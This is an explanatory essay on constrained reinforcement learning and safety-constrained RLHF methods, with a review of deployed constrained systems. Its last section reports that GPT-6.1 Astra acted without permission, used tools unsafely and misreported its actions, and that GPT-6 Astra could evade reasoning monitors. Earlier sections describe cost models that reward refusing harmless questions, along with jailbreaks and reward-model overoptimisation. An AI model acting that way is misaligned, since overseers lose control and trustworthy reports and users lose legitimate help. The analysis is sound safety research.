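Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain demonstrations of a task. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as known and infers a constraint from the demonstrations instead. If an option would have yielded a high reward but no demonstrator took it, a constraint may forbid it.

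In an invented example, couriers can reach a door by an alley, a main road or a towpath, with rewards of 2, 1 and −2. A common assumption is that people choose each option with probability proportional to exp(reward), so they choose better options more often but not always. If nothing is forbidden, couriers would take the alley on about 72 percent of trips, the main road on 27 percent and the towpath on 1 percent. An observer records 20 trips, all on the main road. If the alley were allowed, the chance that none of the 20 trips used it would be less than one in 100 billion, so the algorithm infers that the alley is forbidden.

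The records contain much less evidence about the towpath. With only the alley banned, the couriers would still have had a 38 percent chance of taking the main road every time. Banning the towpath as well raises that chance to 100 percent, which fits the records better. An algorithm that looked only for the best fit would forbid everything that nobody happened to do, so designers need to add a penalty for each extra constraint.

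Many different constraints fit the same 20 trips. The couriers may avoid the alley because children play there, because it is private, or because it is too narrow for a bicycle and a pram. These explanations imply different behaviour on a Sunday night, or in an alley in another town. There may also be no constraint, because the couriers would hardly ever use the alley if it were so unpleasant that its real reward was −4. More trips on the same street at the same hour won't show which explanation is right, but a few trips during school hours might.

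Demonstrations also show what people do, which may not be what they think is right. If every courier rides on the pavement, the algorithm will learn that riding on the pavement is allowed.

### Two policies and a record of which one acted

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* describes an experiment with a learned constraint in Pac-Man. The agent was supposed not to eat ghosts, as in Neufeld's later work, but here it had to learn this from only 100 demonstration games. The researchers would have preferred games played by humans, but used a program they had trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten. They had the program make a random move 3 percent of the time to imitate human error.

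Inverse reinforcement learning estimated that the demonstrator valued eating a dot at about 0.003 (it is worth 10 points in the real game), winning at 0.055 (500 points), eating a ghost at −0.971 (200 points) and losing at −0.234 (−500 points). The algorithm had correctly learned that eating ghosts was by far the worst of these. A policy trained on these estimates ate an average of 0.03 ghosts a game and scored an average of 1,269 points, where the maximum possible without eating ghosts was 1,370. A policy trained on the ordinary game score averaged 1,676 points.

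A third component, the orchestrator, chose at each step which of the two policies would act. Its only input was Pac-Man's distance from the nearest edible ghost, and it learned from a weighted sum of the game score and the inferred values. At moderate weights, it used the score-maximising policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, switched to the constrained policy while ghosts were edible, then switched back. An observer could see which policy was in control at every step.

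This record helps locate faults. If Pac-Man ate a ghost while the constrained policy was acting, the fault would probably lie in the learned constraint. If the other policy was acting, it would probably lie in the orchestrator. But the individual moves of both policies remain unexplained, and the record doesn't show how sensitive the system is to its settings. The agent ate many ghosts when the weight on the constraint was 0.215 or lower, and almost none when it was above 0.22, so an operator who lowered the weight slightly could remove the constraint almost entirely.

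The experiment also avoided the hardest part of the inference, which is working out which events matter. The researchers gave the algorithm a list of four events, including eating ghosts, so it only had to find the values. For the couriers, nobody has supplied a list that includes "children play here".

### Safe RLHF

Observing people helps less with a chatbot, because there is no record of the answers a careful person decides not to give. Developers usually ask people for judgements instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model on the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning terms, the user's prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and one answer is a complete episode.

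A single preference mixes different considerations. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organised answer is more helpful, while a refusal that mentions the law is less harmful. A labeller who can give only one verdict has to decide how much helpfulness is worth in harm, and each labeller may decide differently. Safe RLHF separates the judgements:

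1. Labellers mark each answer as safe or unsafe. A safe answer must pose no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They compare answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the comparisons of helpfulness.
4. A cost model learns from the comparisons of harmlessness and from the safe and unsafe labels.
5. The language model trains on both, with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost.

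The reward model gives each answer y a score R(y), and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. An option that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

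A limit on cost needs a fixed zero point, which the safe and unsafe labels provide. To train the cost model C, Dai and colleagues treat each label as a comparison between the answer y and an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of 0. The probability that a labeller calls y unsafe is then σ(C(y)), where σ is the logistic function. A cost of 0 means an even chance, 2.2 means 90 percent, and −2.2 means 10 percent.

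Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot of 2023, and repeated the process three times. From the second round, researchers also searched for prompts that provoked harmful answers (red-teaming) and added them to the training data. Labellers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. Many of those evaluation prompts were chosen to provoke harm, so neither figure reflects everyday use.

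The final model also became more helpful. Dai and colleagues converted human comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and the model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, evaluators would prefer its answers to Alpaca's about 89 percent of the time on helpfulness and 80 percent on harmlessness. When GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, was the judge instead, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

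These gains come from the whole process, including the extra data and red-teaming, not just from the constraint. To isolate the constraint's effect, Dai and colleagues compared the Lagrangian method with seven fixed penalties on the cost score, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 came closer but still did worse than the Lagrangian method, as judged by GPT-4. In another comparison, ordinary RLHF with a single preference label improved helpfulness notably but reduced harm much less.

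### A safe answer can pay for a harmful one

Dai and colleagues first state the problem with a limit on every answer:

**maximise E[R(y)] subject to C(y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer.**

They then replace it, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer:

**maximise E[R(y)] subject to E[C(y)] + d ≤ 0.**

The developer uses d to adjust how often harmful answers occur. Like the delivery robot's limit, d limits an average, but it is a weaker limit because cost scores, unlike the number of close passes, can be negative, so a very safe answer can offset a harmful one.

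Suppose half of a chatbot's answers score 4.6, meaning 99 percent of labellers would call them harmful, and the other half score −4.6, meaning only 1 percent would. The average score is 0, so the chatbot satisfies the constraint when d = 0. Raising d to 2 still permits up to 28 percent of its answers to be of the harmful kind. If the safe answers become even safer, the constraint permits more harmful ones.

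Safe RLHF's final model did nothing like this, as the 2.45 percent shows. But that figure comes from labellers who read the answers, and nobody could have derived it from the constraint. A developer who wanted to limit the share of harmful answers could score each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, as with close passes. This gives training less guidance, though, because a nearly safe answer gets the same score as an appalling one.

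### What the later methods guarantee

The methods that followed offer stronger theory, nearly all of it about the same average.

HC-RLHF applies the Seldonian approach, including its final safety test, to language models. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of cost, and the resulting model passes the test only if

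average cost score + t·s/√n

is within the limit, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of test answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For 90 percent confidence, t is about 1.28. A model with an average score of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10 would pass a limit of 0 with 4,000 test answers, where the margin is 0.2, and fail with 400, where it is 0.64.

Like the insulin guarantee, this one depends on data that match actual use, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. The guarantee also treats the average as normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of answers. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5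 percent, so it only just supports the claim that the rate is at most 10 percent.

This guarantee measures harm with the cost model, which HC-RLHF trains on comparisons alone. Without the safe and unsafe labels, the data don't determine where zero should be on the cost scale. A cost model that scored every answer 5 points higher would fit the comparisons equally well, but it could fail a language model that had previously passed the test. High confidence that the average cost is below zero therefore doesn't establish that most answers are safe. In a separate check, GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's answers to 100 unseen prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF's answer on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, and rated the other 25 as ties.

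*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF; Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty λ on the excess over the limit, the same method that gave the delivery robot its best mixture of routes. Its theorem says that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. This is because the best policy exceeds the limit only if the extra reward at least matches the penalty, and when rewards can't be negative, the extra reward is at most R_max. If rewards run from 0 to 10, a penalty of 100 keeps the excess within 0.1. If they can also fall to −10, the extra reward can reach 20, so the same bound needs a penalty of 200.

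The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy, which no one can verify for a neural network. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment and don't use R_max. They also say that the method enforces safety in expectation, not for each answer, so "certifiable" describes an average score from their own cost model.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) comes closest to a guarantee about people's judgements. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model without a reward model until preferred answers become more likely. The method trains first on comparisons of helpfulness, then on comparisons of harm with a multiplier, and takes two models instead of Safe RLHF's three. In the paper's theory, people label sampled answers as safe or unsafe during training, and these labels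 update the multiplier. The theorem limits how far the expected true cost can exceed zero, and the excess shrinks as the comparisons cover more of the possible answers.

That bound grows with the number of possible prompts and answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments, there are about 10^450 possible answers of 100 fragments to a single prompt, so the bound is far too loose to describe any real chatbot. A second version of the algorithm seeks out unfamiliar answers and no longer depends on how well the original data cover them, but its bound contains the same number. The experiments also depart from the theory. Human feedback during training is expensive, so Du and colleagues either fix the multiplier at a value from 1 to 4, which makes it an ordinary penalty, or use Safe RLHF's cost model in place of human feedback.

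LARA constrains a model while it answers and leaves its weights alone. In its simplest form, described by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the language model writes several answers and the system shows the user the one with the highest R − λC. Suppose it has these three:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
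|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 | −3 |
| General advice | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Refusal | 1 | −3 | 1 | 2.8 | 7 |

The system gives full instructions at λ = 0, general advice at 0.6 and a refusal at 2. Expected cost falls as λ rises, so the developer can use a quick search on a small set of prompts to find the smallest λ that meets the limit. An operator could tighten the limit in an afternoon without retraining.

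For methods that choose between whole answers, this λ solves the problem with a limit on expected cost, at least for an ideal sampler. Chittepu and colleagues call it a heuristic when the method steers each word as the model writes. They also prove that the estimated λ approaches the right one as the calibration data grow, but the constants in the proof are huge. Even with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ at most 2, and the other setting at 1, keeping one of the error terms below 1 takes nearly 7 billion sampled answers per prompt. The search may work well with far fewer, but the evidence for that is experimental.

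### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods rely on a cost model, either in the guarantee or in the experiments. Pandit and colleagues measured how far a cost model can be from human judgement. They took answers to 1,000 prompts from a Safe RLHF chatbot and from their own chatbot, and scored every answer with both chatbots' cost models. Human experts then reviewed the answers.

| Chatbot | Cost model | Answers passed as safe | Of these, safe according to experts |
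|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 |

Safe RLHF's cost model rejected 906 of its own chatbot's 1,000 answers, and at least 628 of those were safe. It seemed to react to words more than to meaning. In one rejected answer, the chatbot refused to help someone obtain secret government data and called the attempt "dangerous and unethical". The CS-RLHF model rejected fewer safe answers but still passed 56 harmful answers from its own chatbot.

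XSTest is a set of 450 prompts, some dangerous and others that only sound dangerous. According to Safe RLHF's cost model, the Safe RLHF chatbot handled 32 of these prompts correctly, while human reviewers put the number at 400. Training a chatbot to satisfy such a cost model gives it an incentive to refuse harmless questions, though sometimes even a refusal won't satisfy the cost model.

These results are hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' tests, in which the cost model they trained on all three rounds classified about 86 percent of answers correctly. The results may differ because Pandit and colleagues' prompts, which include many disguised requests, are less similar to the training data, or because the two groups applied the model differently. Pandit and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome.

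Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms to comparisons outweighing labels. Five answers to a prompt have five labels but ten comparisons, and if a safe answer loses its comparisons with even safer ones, its score might drift above zero. However, Dai and colleagues' published formula counts an answer's label once for every comparison it appears in. That makes twenty label terms against ten comparisons, so the comparisons should not outweigh the labels. Training on labels alone, as Pandit and colleagues propose, may still be a good remedy, although Dai and colleagues found that a plain safety classifier reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The quality and choice of examples may matter more than the formula.

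False alarms become a bigger problem as a chatbot gives fewer harmful answers. Suppose a cost model correctly classifies 86 percent of harmful answers and 86 percent of harmless ones, and 2.45 percent of answers are harmful, as in Safe RLHF's final round. Among 1,000 answers, it would correctly flag about 21 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 137 harmless ones. About seven out of eight alarms would be false, and further training would mostly teach the chatbot to avoid harmless answers.

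Training can also exploit the opposite error, in which a harmful answer gets a low harm score. Such answers earn the chatbot reward without a penalty, so training favours them, much as it favoured the route where the delivery robot's sensor missed close passes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated the general effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models to score well on the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the original's rose at first and then fell.

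RLHF developers usually limit this by penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Safe RLHF also collected new labels in each round for the latest model's answers. Its cost model classified 95.6 percent of test answers correctly in the first round and 84.5 percent in the second. Part of that drop probably comes from the harder red-team prompts, but it still means that a cost model's accuracy in one round doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in the next.

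Unfamiliar prompts are a related difficulty. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as a scene in a novel. Pandit and colleagues tested both chatbots on 120 jailbreaks that neither had trained on, and counted 98 unsafe answers from Safe RLHF and 14 from CS-RLHF. They used CS-RLHF's own cost model to judge the answers, which favours the chatbot that trained on it. CS-RLHF also did better when people compared the two chatbots on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, but its advantage was much smaller. The people comparing them found CS-RLHF's answer less harmful on 677 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 455.

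The same circularity affects other comparisons. Du and colleagues scored their chatbots with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, which LARA's main evaluation also used. By those scores, raising λ made LARA's answers much less harmful. When GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rated the answers, its harm ratings hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini confuses helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the cost model reacts to alarming words, because LARA would then be choosing answers with fewer such words and no less harm. Only human labels could decide between the two explanations. Safe RLHF's chatbot had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness under both judges, so LARA is not yet as good, although it takes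 less computation.

A developer could improve HC-RLHF's safety guarantee by running the final test on human verdicts instead of cost scores. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues set aside 4,000 prompts for this test. If labellers read 4,000 answers and found 2.45 percent harmful, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the rate on similar prompts was below about 2.9 percent. Cost scores would still guide the training, but the published guarantee would be based on answers that people had read.

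### Whose judgement, and whose limit

Labellers also disagree with each other. In Safe RLHF, they agreed 66.5 percent of the time when judging safety, 69 percent when judging helpfulness, and 61.7 percent when giving a single overall preference. Asking about safety and helpfulness separately therefore raised agreement, but labellers still disagreed about safety about a third of the time. The cost models predicted people's rankings correctly 70 to 76 percent of the time, which may be about as well as a model can do with such inconsistent judgements.

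Du and colleagues model this disagreement as noise, assuming that every answer has one true cost and that labellers' verdicts vary randomly around it. That would be sensible for labelling a blurred photograph, but it can hide harm to a minority. Suppose an answer contains a slur, a fifth of labellers belong to the group it targets, and only they call the answer harmful. The answer's cost is then about −1.4, so it counts as safe. It also lowers the average cost, so the constraint permits a little more harm elsewhere. Adding labellers in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not change the result.

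One remedy is to give each group its own cost function and limit, like the separate limit for each resident on the robot's street. Someone would still have to decide which groups to include, and how to set the limits when one group objects to answers that another needs, as may happen with frank advice about sex or drugs.

In the published work, researchers make most of these decisions. Dai and colleagues set the 14 categories, wrote the guidelines and checked a tenth of the labels against their own judgement. The labellers worked for a data company, earned an estimated 7 to 9 dollars an hour, about twice the local average or more, and were not meant to represent the chatbot's future users. The researchers also chose the limit, a setting called d.

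Pandit and colleagues defined harm more broadly, labelling any answer unsafe if it contained information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's apparent purpose. Under this rule, a locksmith's apprentice and a burglar would get the same refusal. Some disagreement between the two cost models may therefore reflect different definitions of harm, and no accuracy test can determine which definition a chatbot should follow.

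Some developers have tried asking the public. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting list. The participants helped decide which principles the chatbot should follow, but they didn't set a limit on how often it could break them.

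Few people could say whether an average cost score of −4 is strict enough, so a public decision about the limit would need different information. People could discuss whether a rate of 2.45 percent, or about one harmful answer in 41, is acceptable, and they might well answer differently for insults and for instructions on making a weapon. Safe RLHF puts all 14 categories under one limit, so a fall in insults can offset a rise in weapons advice. With a limit for each category, people could at least choose how much of each harm to tolerate.

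## What have constraints achieved in deployed systems?

The results for Safe RLHF come from test prompts, and those for CPO and its successors come almost entirely from simulators. Constrained learners have also controlled real chillers, video encoders and walking robots. Most of these projects limited a temperature, a bitrate or the movement of a joint. A few aimed to prevent injury or unfair treatment, but the evidence from these is weaker or harder to interpret.

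### Cooling

Cooling suits constrained learning because energy use is easy to measure and buildings already have temperature limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments that Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane ran at two sites. One was a chiller plant that cooled several university buildings. The other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

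Every five minutes, the agent read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, such as target temperatures and which equipment to switch on. Its reward was minus the energy the plant used. Limits on the settings were easy to guarantee, because the agent never considered a setting outside the permitted range. Another 24 limits applied to future sensor readings, which the agent could only predict. It chose its settings as follows:

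1. It sampled 100,000 combinations of permitted settings.
2. For each combination, several neural networks predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor would reach.
3. It discarded any combination for which μ + ασ exceeded the limit, where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is how much they disagree, and α sets the caution.
4. From the rest, it usually chose the combination with the lowest energy use, with an allowance for uncertainty. Sometimes it explored another one to gather data.

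Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 8°C, and the networks predict a peak of 7.2°C with a spread of 0.5. At α = 1 the cautious estimate is 7.7, so the agent may use the settings, but at α = 2 it is 8.2 and the agent discards them.

This differs considerably from the textbook CMDP. The limit applies to a predicted peak instead of an average over episodes, and there is no Lagrange multiplier. The networks learn to predict, and the agent applies the constraint only when it chooses an action. Luo and colleagues had found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone, a difficulty Ramirez and colleagues also describe, and impossible to guarantee limits on future readings. Their agent therefore satisfies these limits if its predictions are right, and engineers adjusted it by hand when necessary. A small amount of violation was acceptable.

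The agent and Trane's rule-based controller alternated days so that both faced similar weather. The agent used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and Luo and colleagues report that it satisfied the system's constraints. But the building's own control system also checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment, so both contributed to safe operation.

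*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this as two live field experiments rather than a broad and durable rollout. It also sets a stricter standard than Whittlestone and colleagues for the cooling of Google's data centres. To count that as reinforcement learning, it requires a public primary source showing that the controller didn't use predictive control, in which a system plans its next actions with a model of the plant. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the data-centre one. This gives some support to the view that the data-centre system used reinforcement learning, though an algorithm that predicts outcomes and filters actions is close to predictive control.

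Google's best-known figure, a 40 percent cut in cooling energy, has also drawn criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, as *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes. The same paper cites Zhan and colleagues (2025), who trained a learner on past operating data and reported savings of 14 to 21 percent in another production data centre. They ran the learner for 2,000 hours in total, about twelve weeks, and reported no violations of safety or operating limits.

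*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. One approach it reviews first imitates an existing controller, then corrects unsafe actions after the policy chooses them. This led to far fewer thermal violations than building the limits into the reward, and still saved substantial power.

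### Bitrate, watch time and walking

When YouTube compresses a video, an encoder decides how much detail to keep in each frame, and the finished file has to meet a target bitrate. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained an agent to make these decisions. The bitrate limit applies to every video, so it is a per-episode constraint like the one Sauté RL enforces with a budget. Some videos are much harder to compress than others, so a single penalty is hard to choose. The agent instead competed against its own past results on each video, and won or lost based on both quality and bitrate.

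In tests, the agent produced files that were on average 6.28 percent smaller than those from the encoder's standard method at the same measured quality, and it kept closer to the bitrate target. DeepMind later reported an average saving of 4 percent on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. The saving may have been smaller because the live videos were more varied, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

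*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that was trained to increase watch time under constraints meant to preserve other responses, such as likes, follows and shares. The method first learns a separate policy for each of those responses, then trains a final policy to raise watch time while staying close to the earlier ones. In live tests, it beat the other methods on both watch time and interactions, and Kuaishou put it into full production.

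This is the clearest case of constrained training that reached a mass audience. But the company wants more of every quantity in both the objective and the constraint. A user might care more about a limit on videos watched after midnight, which a CMDP could include.

For legged robots, constraints have mainly saved engineers work. Designers usually combine many reward terms to make a robot walk without overloading its motors or bending its joints too far, and they have to tune a weight for each term. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Yunho Kim and colleagues (2024) turned many of these terms into constraints, which left only one reward weight to tune. An engineer can read a torque limit off a motor's data sheet, which is much easier than guessing how much reward to subtract for each newton-metre of torque. They trained controllers for several robots in simulation, and the controllers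 then worked on real robots over difficult terrain.

### Injury and unfair treatment

Developers of self-driving cars often put fixed rules around a learned planner. In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues trained a planner on 300 hours of expert driving and added a layer that checks each planned path for collisions and physical feasibility. If a path fails, the layer substitutes a safer one. In simulation, the layer prevented 95 percent of the collisions that occurred when the planner drove alone. The combined system also drove a real car in central San Francisco. The planner learned by imitating people rather than by reinforcement learning, but the layer would work the same way with either.

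Waymo's driverless taxis have a far longer record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of driving with estimates for human drivers in the same areas and found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. This is the best long-run evidence on injuries for any learned system in this group. The comparison covers the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps, remote support and choice of streets, so it doesn't show what constraints contributed or whether Waymo trained any part with them.

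Thomas and colleagues studied insulin dosing in simulation. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Guangyu Wang and colleagues tested a reinforcement learner on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, and hospital patients often improve with ordinary care. If the true risk of a severe episode were 17 percent per patient, there would still be a 5 percent chance that none of the 16 patients had one.

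The most direct attempt to limit unfair treatment comes from advertising. The US Department of Justice accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of discriminating in how it delivered housing advertisements, and they settled in 2022. Meta then built a system that compares the people who see an advertisement with those eligible to see it. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system uses reinforcement learning to adjust advertisement rankings and reduce the difference between the two groups. Meta tested the system in live controlled experiments, found a significant improvement in its fairness measure, and applied it to housing advertisements for all US users.

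The public targets that followed from the settlement required the gap to be at most 10 percent by the end of 2023 for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. If half the eligible audience were women, for example, an advertisement would meet this limit if women accounted for 40 to 60 percent of its views. This is a chance constraint, so it doesn't limit the gap for the remaining 8.3 or 19 percent of advertisements.

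Here the limit comes from a legal settlement, while the learner simply gets rewarded for a smaller gap.

| Strength of evidence | Case | What the limit concerned | How the system handled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Insulin before meals, Thomas and colleagues | Low blood sugar | Safety test before accepting a policy | No harmful policy in 200 trials |
| Supervised trial | Legged robots, Yunho Kim and colleagues | Joints and motors | Constrained training | Real robots walked, with one reward weight to tune |
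| Supervised trial | Driving, Vitelli and colleagues | Collisions | Outside rules | 95% fewer collisions, in simulation |
| Supervised trial | Insulin in hospital, Wang and colleagues | Blood sugar | Reward | Lower glucose, no severe lows in 16 patients |
| Live test | Two buildings, Luo and colleagues | Temperatures and equipment | Filter on predicted readings, plus outside checks | 9% and 13% less energy |
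| Live test | Data centre, Zhan and colleagues | Safe operation | Learner trained on past data | 14–21% less energy, no violations in 2,000 hours |
| Live test | YouTube, Mandhane and colleagues | Bitrate | Reward for beating past results | 4% lower bitrate |
| Live test, then rollout | Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues | Likes, follows and shares | Constrained training | More watch time and more interactions |
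| Live test, then rollout | Housing advertisements, Timmaraju and colleagues | Unequal delivery | Reward, with a legal limit | Smaller gap between groups |
| Long-run record | Waymo taxis, Kusano and colleagues | Injuries | Whole vehicle | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes |

Nine of the ten systems operated in the real world, and four of those nine concern injury or unfair treatment. No one showed that constrained training reduced the harm in any of the four. The driving trial relied on outside rules, the insulin trial had no comparison group, the advertising system used a reward instead of a constraint, and the effects of individual components can't be separated in the Waymo record. The two systems that used constrained training in the stricter sense, at Kuaishou and on legged robots, applied it to commercial and engineering limits.

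Engineering limits have moral stakes too. If the chiller fails in a heatwave, the clinic's patients will suffer. The difference is that engineers mostly agree on what temperature is and where to measure it, so they can quickly tell when the system has broken a limit.

### Why a good result may not transfer

The real world differs from a simulator in friction, delays, sensor noise and other ways. Robotics engineers usually vary these properties at random when they train a policy in simulation, so that it learns to cope with a range of them. A limit on the average then applies across the whole range, so a robot could meet it by never overloading its motors on nine simulated floors and often overloading them on a tenth. If the customer's warehouse has the tenth kind of floor, the robot will break the limit every day even though it passed its test.

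Learning from real data avoids the need for a simulator but ties the policy to past conditions. The cooling agent retrained every day, and a month gave it about 10,000 examples. Daily retraining helps when a building changes slowly, but less on the first very hot day after a mild month. The networks' predictions should differ more in unfamiliar weather, which would make the agent act more cautiously, but the networks all learned from the same records and could make the same mistake.

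Most trials are far too short to measure how often rare violations occur. By the same rule of three that applies to test episodes, 2,000 hours (about twelve weeks) without a violation are consistent with a rate of up to 0.15 percent per hour, or about 13 violations a year. This calculation assumes that the hours are independent, but thermal problems tend to cluster during heatwaves and equipment failures, so a twelve-week trial may include only a few events that really test the constraints.

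A deployed system can also meet its limit while causing harm that nobody measures. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's system reduced the gap between groups but also raised what advertisers paid per person reached. A landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach fewer people. Compliance with the settlement was measured in views rather than individuals, and the terms allowed Meta to narrow a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the better-served group without showing it to more people in the other group.

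Outside safety layers can also hide a poor policy. Two delivery robots could each cause one close pass in a thousand trips, even though their policies differ. The first tries to pass too closely on one trip in ten, and a shield stops 99 percent of these attempts. The second has no shield and tries only once in a thousand trips. Their records would look identical until the shield's camera failed. Over 100 trips without a working shield, the first robot would cause about ten close passes and the second would probably cause none.

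The San Francisco planner resembles the first robot. If the rules removed 95 percent of its collisions, the planner alone had 20 times as many. The combination may still be sensible, since no one proposed removing the rules. But a developer who publishes only the final collision count leaves out how much that count depends on the rules. The developer could show this by also reporting the number of interventions. A rise in interventions would also provide a warning, before anyone got hurt, that the policy or the street had changed.

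### GPT-6.1 Astra

Language-model agents write and run code, operate browsers and use other people's services, so they too need limits on what they may do. OpenAI had planned to release one such agent, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, internal tests found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission. The tests also found that it used external tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

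Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain described the balance between persistence and staying in scope as difficult to find, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

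A CMDP could express that balance, with reward for completed tasks, a cost for each unauthorised action, and a limit on the cost. Neither the press reports of the decision nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the preceding model shows that OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra this way. The overview, published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, attributes that model's better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading of its behaviour during reinforcement learning. The grading might include a penalty or a constraint, but the overview doesn't specify. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore evidence that agents need limits and that tests before release can catch violations, but it doesn't show whether constrained optimisation works.

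The overview describes something similar to a limit that an operator can tighten without retraining. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse requests more readily when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk. But the overview gives no target rate of harmful answers for this setting, which a constraint would require.

Measuring the cost would probably be the hardest part of applying constrained training to such an agent. The delivery robot's sensor can miss a close pass, but the robot does nothing to conceal it. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its own actions, so a cost function couldn't rely on its reports. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that its models write out before they act. In its overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra includes less incriminating information in this reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers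 instruct it to. If the cost function counted only the violations that a monitor detected, training would favour agents that evade detection as well as agents that avoid violations.

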